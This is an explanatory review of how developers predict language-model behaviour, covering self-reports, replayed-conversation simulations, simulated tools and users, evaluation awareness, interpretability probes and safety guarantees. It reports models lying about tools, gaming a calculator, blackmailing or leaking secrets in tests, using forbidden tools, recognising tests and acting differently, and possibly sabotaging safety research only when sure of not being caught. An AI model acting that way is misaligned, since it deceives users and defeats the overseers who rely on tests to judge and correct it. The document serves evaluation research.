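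A few results are consistent with some self-knowledge. With the exact items, self-predictions added a little information beyond the average behaviour of other models (a partial correlation of 0.12), mainly for sycophancy and demographic bias. This might reflect careful reading of the items rather than self-knowledge, since any information missing from the other models' average would count. The larger models' self-reports were better than the smaller models' by only 0.02, but the interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so the study can't exclude a useful improvement. Three of the 13 outcomes specified in advance failed on the held-out data. One was that self-knowledge would be concentrated in two of the evaluations, a pattern that disappeared under new conditions.

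The poor result for substitute scenarios suggests that observing a model does not always predict its behaviour better than asking it. The scenarios did much better, with a correlation of 0.56, in one evaluation where models face a choice such as whether to blackmail someone. The correlation fell to 0.27 when the scenario writer was given the original items. The new scenarios copied the format of an email inbox but seldom recreated the pressure that had led models to misbehave.

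### Why other models are such an uneven guide

The average behaviour of other models was the best predictor overall, but its correlation ranged from −0.09 to 0.89. The table compares it with self-prediction from the exact items.

| Behaviour measured | Conditions in final test | Other models' average | Self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | 23 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
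| Answering questions correctly | 23 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Lying under pressure | 9 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | 23 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 10 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Handing an airline customer over to a human | 7 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Treating people differently by age, race or sex | 33 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die | 24 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
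| Breaking an airline's rules for a customer | 7 | −0.09 | 0.11 |

The average across other models predicts a model's behaviour well when that behaviour depends more on the situation than on the model. Subjects that are hard for one language model are usually hard for others, so other models' scores closely predict a model's accuracy. The test that offers points for wrong answers uses the same subjects, and models may give wrong answers for points partly because they are unsure of the right ones. Models differ much more in when they break an airline's rules, and knowing what other models do doesn't help predict when a given model will break them.

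Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliable variation is specific to a model as

1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation with other models' average and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 56%. It was around 4% for answering questions correctly and 97% for breaking the airline's rules. The second figure is the more interesting one for self-knowledge, because a model that knew itself would have had plenty to report. Its self-predictions reached only 0.11. But the test had just seven conditions, and the model saw only the start of each long conversation, so this is weaker evidence than the large share suggests.

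The 0.53 is therefore a poor standard for judging self-reports. Obtaining it requires testing other models in the same conditions, whereas a self-report can be about a situation that nobody has tested. Blandfort and Pawar use it to separate shared behaviour from individual behaviour, not as a minimum score for self-prediction. It is still a practical baseline for a developer who has already tested earlier models, but like the "no change" forecast that OpenAI's simulation failed to beat, it will miss whatever is new about a model.

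### Models trained to predict themselves

Earlier research seemed to show that language models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. Blandfort and Pawar report that Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own responses, and interpreted the results as evidence of this privileged access. Each prediction concerned a single response. For example, a model might be given a prompt and asked to predict the second word of its reply.

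Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training on four models, using 30,000 examples for each. They then checked whether the models had also become better at predicting their own behaviour across situations. The last two columns give the correlation between a model's self-report and its behaviour.

| Model | Correct about a single response, before | After | Self-report across situations, before | After |
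|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% | 73.6% | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% | 70.2% | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% | 64.7% | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% | 71.4% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The two sets of findings are compatible because a model can learn to predict its next response without learning how often it lies, gives in to users or breaks rules. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that when a model reads a prompt, its internal calculations already contain information about the reply it is about to give, and that training can teach it to report that information. On their account, no single calculation contains the model's rate of lying across hundreds of situations, so to find that rate the model would have to work through many situations and average the results.

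The hypothesis doesn't fully explain the results. A model that sees the exact test items can work through them one by one, and the researchers did the averaging, so the model didn't have to. Training on single responses should have helped the models work through the items, but the correlation rose only from 0.45 to 0.50 for Llama and fell for Gemma and DeepSeek. One possible reason is that an item, unlike the second word of a reply, may depend on later events such as the user's objection.

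Blandfort and Pawar also trained models directly on records of their own behaviour. They measured how often each model says yes to various kinds of question, then trained it to report those rates. The models became much better at reporting their rates for kinds of question left out of the training, but they did not improve broadly across the other evaluations.

Training the models to describe their behaviour also changed that behaviour. One measure was how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when endorsing it means answering yes than when it means answering no. Training shifted this gap by about 27 percentage points for Llama and 5 for Gemma. A developer who trains a model to describe itself therefore needs to measure its behaviour again afterwards, because the description may partly fit the model as it was before training.

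## Whether a simulated setting is close enough to real use

If a system can't reliably describe its own behaviour, a developer has to observe it, and before release this has to be done in a simulation. OpenAI's replayed conversations closely predicted how often the system would lie about tools, but their estimate for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues tried to find out which parts of the simulation were unrealistic enough to cause such errors.

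### Separating two sources of error

A replay can mislead because the simulated environment differs from the real product, for instance when a search tool returns different results, or because users' requests have changed since the developer collected the conversations. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by replaying GPT-5.4 after its release, once on conversations from GPT-5.2's users and once on conversations from its own. The table illustrates their three comparisons with invented rates per 100,000 replies.

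| Comparison | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own users' conversations, against its real rate | Faults in the simulated environment | 80 / 100 = 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, against the replay on its own | Distribution shift in the conversations | 120 / 80 = 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, against its real rate | The whole error of the forecast | 120 / 100 = 1.2 |

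In this example the two errors partly cancel. Fixing the environment alone would make the forecast worse, leaving it too high by a factor of 1.5, so a developer who looked only at the total error might undo a good fix.

In the real data, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was that their software for generating replies differed from the real product's, and they have since corrected this. This is encouraging, because developers can fix software more easily than they can foresee what users will ask.

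The figure of 2.5 may be unreliable, though, because it comes from replays inside the faulty environment. If that environment lacked whatever leads GPT-5.4 to use its browser as a calculator, both replays would show few cases of this behaviour, and comparing them would not show how much the change in conversations mattered.

A developer can compare the forecast for a new model with the real rate only after release, but it can replay the current model on that model's own conversations at any time. For GPT-5.2, such a replay gave 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies, while the real rate was 56.0. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was also too low, so the replay would have been a useful warning. For sexual content it would have been misleading, because the replay of GPT-5.2 was slightly too high (100.3 against a real rate of 88.7) but the forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low (92.1 against 110.2).

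### Simulating an agent's tools

Faults in the environment are hardest to avoid when a system acts as an agent that carries out long tasks with tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls to read files, run programs and contact other computers. It is hard to rebuild all of those files and services as they were on a given day. Running an unreleased agent on the live versions could cause the damage that the developer wants to predict, such as a leak of private data.

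Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model write the responses that the tools would have given. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used the coding agent Codex, and gave the second model four kinds of information:

- The original session. If the new agent makes the same tool call as the old one, it can get the same result, including chance failures such as a lost connection. Such failures matter because they often lead to misbehaviour.
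- A copy of the code as it was at the time. When a command needs nothing from outside, the second model can run it on the copy and report what really happens.
- A searchable collection of tool calls and responses from other sessions, which shows what a given tool's output usually looks like.
- Access to network services that allows reading but no changes.

A discriminator test measured realism. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was given the start of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information, it wrongly picked the simulated one in 11.6% of cases. With all four kinds of information, it did so in 49.5%, where 50% is chance. Each kind helped on its own, and the benefits seemed to add up.

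This is a large improvement in how the simulation looks, but it doesn't establish that an agent will misbehave at the same rate in both settings. Suppose that 1% of simulated sessions contain a misbehaviour that never occurs in real ones, and that the other 99% are perfect copies. The best possible judge would recognise the 1% and guess on the rest, so it would be right in

1% + 99% / 2 = 50.5% of cases.

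OpenAI's judge was also right in 50.5% of cases. But this imaginary simulation would predict 1,000 cases of misbehaviour per 100,000 sessions when the true number was zero. Lying about tools, one of the more common faults in GPT-5.4, occurred in about 200 of every 100,000 replies. A test of general realism is too coarse to check rates that low.

A judge may also overlook differences that affect the agent. The researchers improved the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, which made the test harder but also fitted the simulator to that judge. A judge not used in the tuning would give a fairer result, for the same reason that forecasters test on held-out data.

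A direct comparison of misbehaviour rates is more informative. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own coding sessions with simulated tools, the rates agreed with the real ones "just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI. But this was the easy case, because the original session is most useful when the agent repeats what the old agent did, and a new agent may act differently.

How realistic a simulation needs to be depends on its purpose, as Parker's approach would suggest. The University of York's *2.7 Using simulation*, part of its guidance on the safety of robots and autonomous systems, gives the example of testing how a vehicle senses its surroundings. The simulation must closely reproduce the sensors' raw data and how the environment affects the sensors, but it doesn't need a detailed model of how the vehicle moves. Engineers can choose which details to reproduce because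 they understand how sensors work, but developers don't have a comparable understanding of chatbots to guide that choice.

### Simulated users

Deployment simulation keeps real users' messages but stops after one reply. To test an agent through a whole conversation, evaluators often use another language model to play the user. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, a simulated customer makes a request, such as for a refund or a new flight. A program then checks whether the agent made the right changes to the company's database.

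*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) both replaced the simulated customers with people while keeping the agent the same.

| | Zhou, Sun and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 165, for an airline and a shop | 18, for a shop |
| People | 451, mostly English-speaking and in the US | About 40 in each of nine groups, from the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria |
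| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Agent's success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (US participants) |
| Agent's success with simulated users | Up to 77.8%, depending on the simulator | 50% (the average set by the choice of tasks) |

Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried general-purpose models as customers, and most of them made the agent look better than it was with people. The simulated customers gave more information at once and complained less than people did. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. Prompting another model to behave more like a real customer brought some features closer to people's but made the overall match worse.

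Seshadri and colleagues found that the choice of simulator alone could change the agent's success rate, from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also found large errors at particular levels of difficulty. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation.

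The way they chose the tasks probably exaggerates these gaps. They sorted tasks by the agent's results in five simulated runs, and an agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task will fail it five times in a row about 17% of the time. The agent was therefore likely to do better on some of the "impossible" tasks if it tried them again, even with the same simulated customer.

That problem cannot explain the differences between groups of people, because they all did tasks from the same set. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of American participants who spoke Standard American English, but 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. A simulation of customers in general gives one success rate, so that rate must be wrong for at least one of these groups.

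Both studies asked people to play a customer, and someone who really wants a refund may be more persistent. It is also unclear what counts as success. Zhou, Sun and colleagues report that when τ-bench's program marked a conversation as a failure, the human participants judged it successful 70.6% of the time.

Evaluators could screen simulated users with a realism score, but the score itself needs testing. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work. Three existing sets of realism measures detected six, five and six of the ten faults. Their combined scores rated the users who approved broken work above the normal ones.

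The researchers then designed a set of measures that detected all ten faults. However, they developed the measures in response to those faults and counted a fault as detected if any one measure fell reliably, so the result is weaker than it sounds. On one of the new measures, errors also cancelled each other out. The normal simulated users talked for longer than real people do, so cutting their conversations short made them look more realistic on average, even though they left before checking the work.

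### Recognising a test

Even a realistic environment may contain signs that it is a test. Evaluation awareness is a system's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. If a system behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will make it look safer than it is.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. First, they gave a separate copy of the model a finished conversation and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They also used another program to search GPT-5.2's written reasoning, second for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and third for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how others will oversee or grade the work.

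| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations classified as tests | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning that mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The ordinary tests ranged from mathematics problems to scenarios designed to tempt a model to deceive. The model recognised nearly all of them, mostly from obvious features such as the format of an exam question. The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from people who were trying out the chatbot or wanted help with schoolwork.

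On these measures, replayed conversations are much closer to real use than ordinary tests are. But the comparison replayed GPT-5.2 on its own users' conversations, so it doesn't show how a new model would classify a replay of an older model's conversations. The percentages could also be similar because the model calls nearly everything real, and it might still pick out the replay if it saw a real and a replayed conversation side by side.

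The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a side-by-side comparison of this kind on its own simulation. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, took records of their colleagues' work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and had the simulation recreate the tasks. They then showed three of Anthropic's models pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

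But the institute built the simulation to study whether a model working as a research assistant in an AI company would secretly sabotage safety research. Models could still tell those scenarios from real work, often because the stakes were unusually high. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish test awareness that comes from the environment, such as an implausible response from a tool, from test awareness that comes from the task. They greatly reduced the first kind, but the second may be unavoidable because companies seldom give today's models such sensitive work. The second kind would harm a forecast less if the real work looked just as suspicious to the model once companies began assigning it.

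### Whether awareness changes behaviour

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model to write computer code in a distinctive style during tests but not in real use. When they altered the model's internal signals to resemble those of real use, it wrote in that style less often. This shows that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it is in a test. But the researchers had trained this model to behave that way, and the experiment doesn't show how often other models do the same.

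Similar alterations to models without such training changed both how often the models mentioned being in a test and their safety-related behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) warns against concluding that one change caused the other. The alteration might affect refusals directly, because the same internal signals are involved in mentioning tests and refusing requests. The paper's experiment found that some of a model's units are involved in both.

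OpenAI's data support the same conclusion as the training experiment but are also indirect. An AI monitor judged that reasoning about tests influenced GPT-5.2's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. But Souly and colleagues observed that models often mentioned a possible test and then did the task as if it were real. The evidence makes awareness a serious concern, but it doesn't give developers a correction to apply to a forecast. At least one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026).

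Each measure of awareness can also miss cases. Asking a model about a conversation afterwards doesn't show whether it recognised the test while it was answering. Searching its reasoning for remarks about being tested finds only what it writes down. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, states that a lack of such remarks is no evidence that the model is unaware.

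Heidari and colleagues compared what six openly available models wrote about being tested with the models' internal signals. For every model, a simple formula applied to the internal signals could separate test prompts from ordinary chats fairly well. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness of being tested, and the prompts with the strongest internal signal were hardly more likely than others to produce a remark about it. The internal measure is also uncertain, because the test prompts differed from the chats in subject and style, and the formula might have picked up those differences instead of awareness of being tested.

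None of these methods would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in the four models they tested, but they caution that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it, or after a trigger their tests did not include.

### Observed people and the Lucas critique

Researchers who study people have long had to deal with subjects who behave differently when watched. Psychologists call this the Hawthorne effect, after experiments at an American factory in the 1920s and 1930s, although later analysts have questioned whether the original data show it. Drivers who slow down near a speed camera are a familiar example. A traffic engineer can measure how fast people normally drive by hiding the detector. This doesn't require a theory of why drivers fear fines, because drivers can't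 react to a detector they don't see.

Hiding the detector would not solve a problem that the economist Robert Lucas described in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He argued that relations found in past data can break when a government changes its policy, because people change their decisions in response. For example, past data might show that unemployment is lower when inflation is higher, and a government might then try to keep unemployment low by keeping inflation high. But if the relation arose because higher prices surprised firms and workers, it will disappear once they expect the higher inflation and adjust wages and prices to it. Lucas concluded that economists need a theory of how people form expectations and make decisions, because the way people do this should stay the same when the policy changes.

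The comparison with AI is imperfect because firms and workers can adjust to a new policy by themselves, while a released language model usually stays the same until its developer retrains it. But its developer and users do adjust. Suppose a company finds that replayed conversations predict real deception well, and then trains its next model until it rarely deceives anyone in the replays. The training might make the model more honest everywhere, or only in conversations like those in the replays. The company can't tell which from the earlier relation between simulated and real rates, because it measured that relation when nobody was training models on the replays. Users may also give a better model harder work.

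### Whether realism can replace a theory

A language model that receives exactly the same input in a test and in real use will give each possible reply with the same probability in both, whatever it can infer about tests. So if a simulation reproduced every input exactly, a developer would not need to know how the model responds to being tested. Replayed chats come close to this, because real users wrote the messages. The remaining differences include the software, the tools and the removal of personal details.

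The argument gets weaker when the match is only approximate. A small difference might have no effect, or it might cause an error as large as the one for calculator hacking. In a long agent task, such differences have many chances to change the outcome, since each simulated tool response influences what the agent does next. To decide which differences are harmless, the developer needs to know something about what affects the behaviour.

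Experiments can supply part of that knowledge. A developer could run the same tasks in several versions, from obvious tests to close imitations of real use, and measure the rate of misbehaviour in each. If the rate barely changed, the small remaining gap between the most realistic version and real use would be less worrying. If the rate rose steadily with realism, the developer would have reason to expect a still higher rate after release. The developer could draw either conclusion without knowing why the model responds as it does, but would have to assume that the pattern continues beyond the most realistic version, just as extending a trend to larger models or later years assumes that the trend continues.

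That assumption is hardest to defend for the sabotage that Souly and colleagues looked for. Developers have few real cases of sabotage on which to base a simulation, and a model that waits until it is confident it won't be caught might behave equally well in every version of the test. The developer would then need evidence about how the model decides when to act, as well as a more realistic simulation.

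## Whether knowledge of a model's internal workings improves prediction

If a developer could tell from a model's internal calculations how it decides when to act, the developer could foresee misbehaviour that behavioural tests had missed. This possibility is the main appeal of the view that a theory must come first. The limits that Bellot, Richens and Everitt derived apply to an observer who sees only behaviour. A developer can also read every number inside its own model, but it is difficult to know what those numbers mean.

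Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model. It could help to explain a behaviour already observed, to detect it while it happens, or to predict it in new conditions. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a similar division in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. Only success at the third task would show that knowledge of a model's internal workings improves prediction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) think it unclear, in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, whether current methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

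### Finding a mechanism and testing it

A language model turns each piece of a prompt into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and updates this list in a series of layers. A feature is a pattern in these numbers that stands for something, such as the language of the text. A circuit is a set of connected parts of the model that uses features to produce an answer. Researchers can look for a feature by training a probe, a simple formula that reads a property from the hidden state. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but the model may not use it.

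To find out what the model uses, researchers intervene. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, include a task in which a model must say whether a price lies between two limits. A sensible procedure would check the price against each limit and answer yes if it passes both checks. Suppose researchers suspect that one part of the hidden state holds the result of the lower check. They run the model on two questions:

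- Is $7 between $5 and $10? (Yes.)
- Is $3 between $5 and $10? (No, it is too low.)

Researchers copy the suspected part of the hidden state from the second run into the first, then let the first run finish. If that part holds the result of the lower check, the answer should change from yes to no. Copying the same part from a question about $12 should leave the answer as yes, because $12 also passes the lower check. A search algorithm looks for the part of the hidden state where such swaps most often have the expected effect.

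Even a successful intervention can be ambiguous. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training text mentions no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. An intervention might show that some part of the model makes its Spanish masculine, but that part could be responding to doctors or to men, and tests on similar text can't distinguish the two. Only a response to doctors would be a bias. They also describe a feature for refusing requests, which researchers found in chats but which did not carry over when the same model read web pages. An explanation, like a track record, can therefore fail under distribution shift.

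### Spotting wrong answers to altered questions

Huang and colleagues tested whether a known mechanism helps predict which of a model's answers are right. They used Llama 3 8B on five tasks, located the mechanism with ordinary questions, and then altered the questions in ten ways that made the model less accurate. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, copies the located part of the hidden state from a new question into several questions the model has already answered correctly. If those runs give the answers the mechanism implies, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new question is right.

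They compared this with the model's confidence (the probability it assigned to its answer) and with an ordinary probe. The table shows five of the ten tests. As with the forecasts from demand ratings, guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

| Task and alteration | Model's accuracy, before and after | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
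| Price within limits, new currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Working out who receives something, names from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 97%, 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

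Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten tests. Its advantage was largest on tasks whose steps the researchers knew, and smaller on the exam, where they knew little beyond the multiple-choice format.

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tried the same methods on computer code. Two open models wrote programs and then judged, poorly, whether each one worked. The researchers tried to predict which verdicts were right. They trained the predictors on one programming language and tested them on another, or trained them on programming puzzles and tested them on practical tasks. The value probe in the table reads the located mechanism without intervening on it.

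| Method | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, new language | Qwen3-Coder, practical tasks | gpt-oss, practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.643 | 0.536 | 0.552 | 0.598 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.668 | 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.478 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.728 | 0.691 | 0.453 | 0.572 |
| Value probe | 0.728 | 0.646 | 0.485 | 0.599 |

For Qwen3-Coder in a new language, the value probe beat the best method that ignored mechanism by 0.042 ± 0.021. For gpt-oss, neither mechanism-based method did significantly better. On practical tasks, Qwen3-Coder's mechanism was a worse predictor than its confidence. The gain in new languages came mostly from identifying problems that the model judges badly, and much less from distinguishing good verdicts from bad ones on the same problem.

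How strongly a part of a model controls an answer turned out to be a poor guide to how well that part predicts whether the answer is right. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the located part had the intended effect on the verdict more than 90% of the time, but that part predicted whether the verdict was right no better than a random part did. This makes sense if the part passes on right and wrong verdicts alike.

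Both studies are evidence that a model's hidden state can be used to detect doubtful answers, including in altered conditions. The model has to process a question before anyone can read the resulting hidden state, so these methods can't forecast how it will handle requests that nobody has written yet. A developer who has the requests can usually run the model and look at its replies. The methods are useful when checking those replies would take a lot of work.

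Other work on detection is similarly mixed. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe that detects when a model mixes up details in its prompt. The probe still beat the model's own confidence by an average of 0.10 when the vocabulary or the surrounding text changed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long texts and conversations with many turns. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict when a model would be sensitive to shortcuts in physics questions. The probe clearly beat a classifier based on the model's written reasoning, but its lead over a measure of the model's uncertainty was 0.033, with an interval that included zero (−0.074 to 0.141).

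### Predicting the rule a model will follow

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, came closer to real prediction. They trained 270 very small models to classify strings of brackets. Every training string satisfied both of two rules or neither. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. The string "())(" satisfies only the first. All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, so researchers could not tell from the scores which rule each model would apply to a string like this. The models' behaviour on such strings was therefore underdetermined, but researchers could check it afterwards by testing them.

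The researchers looked at attention, which governs how much a model draws on each symbol when it answers. Models usually applied the stricter rule to the new strings if they had components that, on familiar strings, reliably distinguished the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Knowing whether a model had these components added information beyond a baseline that used only the models' training settings, such as the number of layers.

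But the components did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When the researchers disabled them, some turned out to have been suppressing the stricter rule. The forecast therefore relied on a correlation across many models, which is closer to Breiman's approach than to a theory of mechanism. A developer of large models has only a few of them and seldom knows the possible rules in advance. Rules can be hard to anticipate even in single-layer models, some of which judged the new strings by the first bracket alone, although that rule would have given many wrong answers in training.

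In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether evidence from a model's internals improves forecasts when the forecaster has also seen some of the model's behaviour. They trained 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules, each based on one to four of ten facts. For example, a rule might approve a forbidden action only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. They also trained some copies to explain their decisions truthfully and others to explain them falsely, while the rest gave no explanation. A forecaster built from two GPT models saw ten decisions and predicted 90 others. The table shows how often it was right.

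| Information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The same, and the model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| The same, and estimates of each fact's influence on the answer | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| The same, and features from a sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| The same, and a traced circuit | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
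| Ten decisions, given to a program that tries out possible rules | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

A sparse autoencoder splits the hidden state into many candidate features. Neither this method nor circuit tracing reliably improved prediction, though both are prominent. Estimates of influence added about four to six points, but asking the model was better when it explained itself truthfully. The program in the last row used no internal evidence, only the knowledge that the rule was a short series of tests on the facts, and it nearly matched the best internal method when the model's explanations were false. Correctly guessing the general form of a rule can apparently help almost as much as examining the model's internals.

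All 100 inputs were of the same kind, so the study tested prediction of new cases but not of new conditions. Zhong and colleagues argue that their artificial rules make the task easier than a real audit, so the failures are a bad sign for harder tasks. But their model had only two billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and the methods might do better on behaviour learned in ordinary training.

A different approach would calculate a network's failure rate directly from its parameters, which could matter most for rare failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* notes that such calculations can beat sampling in wide networks with random parameters, even for improbable outputs. However, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) explains that its method has good guarantees only for untrained networks, whereas developers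 want to predict behaviour that training produces.

### How near a general theory is

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of training itself is emerging, which they call "learning mechanics". Their evidence includes simplified networks whose learning they can solve exactly, and regularities that recur across very different models. But they describe current understanding as primitive and say that theory plays little part in everyday practice.

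One success of the theory of infinitely wide neural networks is a prediction about larger models. Developers must choose a learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments a model makes during training, and testing different values on a huge model is expensive. Theorists worked out how to scale a network's settings so that the best learning rate stays nearly the same as the network gets wider, which lets developers find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. However, the theory does not fully explain why the method works so well on real networks, whose width is finite.

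The theory is meant mainly to predict averages, as a theory of gases predicts pressure and not the path of each molecule. A scaling law for a model's loss describes one such average, but even here the theory is incomplete. Researchers can fit the curve to data but cannot reliably derive its steepness from first principles. Even a complete theory of average loss might be of little use for predicting a particular behaviour. The increase in lying about tools with GPT-5.4, for example, affected only about 142 of every 100,000 replies. If replies are of similar length and the loss on those 142 changed by 10%, the average would change by only about 0.014%. Forecasts of task performance from scaling laws also become unreliable at the step from loss to behaviour.

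Sceptics point out that decades of work have produced no theory, that the networks theorists understand are much simpler than a language model, and that a theory of small parts will miss the behaviour people care about. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers now have far more to measure, and that partial theories are already useful. They concede that extending their theory to language models will take considerable time. They answer the last objection by comparing their theory of learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They place learning mechanics farthest from the psychology and call interpretability "largely a qualitative science". By their own account, then, success in learning mechanics would not be enough to forecast deception.

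### Guarantees that depend on a model of the world

Another proposal asks for a theory of the AI system's surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want AI systems to come with a quantitative safety guarantee. It has three components:

- A world model describes how the system's actions affect its environment.
- A safety specification states what must or must not happen.
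- A verifier produces a proof or a numerical bound showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For an AI that controls an insulin pump, the world model might be a set of equations for how food and insulin change a patient's blood sugar. The specification might limit the chance of dangerously low blood sugar to one in a million per day. The world model should cover every effect relevant to the specification, though it need not be complete. Where feasible, it should also err on the side of caution. For example, it could allow for a range of responses to insulin instead of assuming an average patient. If the range is too wide, though, there might be no dose that the verifier could approve.

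The guarantee holds for patients only if the world model holds for them. In general,

chance of harm ≤ chance of harm if the world model is right + chance that it is wrong.

If the proof gives one in a million for the first term but there is a 1% chance that the equations omit something important, such as the effect of a fever, the total bound is about 1%, and a better proof would hardly change it. By the 3/n rule, the developer would need about three million independent days without an exception to show by testing alone that real patients fall outside the model's limits on fewer than one day in a million. Those days would also have to resemble the ones on which patients will use the pump. The developer therefore faces the same validation problem for the world model as for the original predictor.

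Later work only partly closes the gap. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems learn world models whose errors they can measure and correct as they go. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) writes the world model as a program and checks that the program reproduces the stated rules exactly, but acknowledges that errors can remain in the specification and in perception. If the pump's sensor reports normal blood sugar when the true level is low, even a flawless program will calculate the wrong dose. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, adds that accurate predictions are not enough to establish safety, because a system can also make mistakes when it evaluates its options or carries out an action.

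Moving the question from the AI's internal workings to the effects of its actions can still be worthwhile. The world model for a factory robot's arm could come largely from mechanics, a settled theory with a long record. If the verifier could bound the consequences of the arm's movements, the developer would not need to explain why the AI chooses each one. A guarantee that a chatbot won't deceive its users would be much harder to obtain, because it would need a specification of deception and a model of how people come to believe what they read, and no settled theory provides either.

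## What standards and regulators accept as proof of validity

No settled theory explains how chatbots come to deceive people, but regulators in other fields have often had to rely on predictors without such a theory. They have had to decide what evidence to accept from banks that forecast which borrowers will default, chemical companies that forecast which substances are toxic, and medical device makers that simulate how an implant will wear.

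In these fields, the model under review is usually the predictor. For example, a bank supervisor checks whether a credit model predicts borrowers' behaviour accurately. With a general-purpose chatbot, the model's own behaviour is being predicted, and the predictor is a test or a simulation. The lessons from other fields therefore apply mainly to methods of predicting that behaviour, such as deployment simulation.

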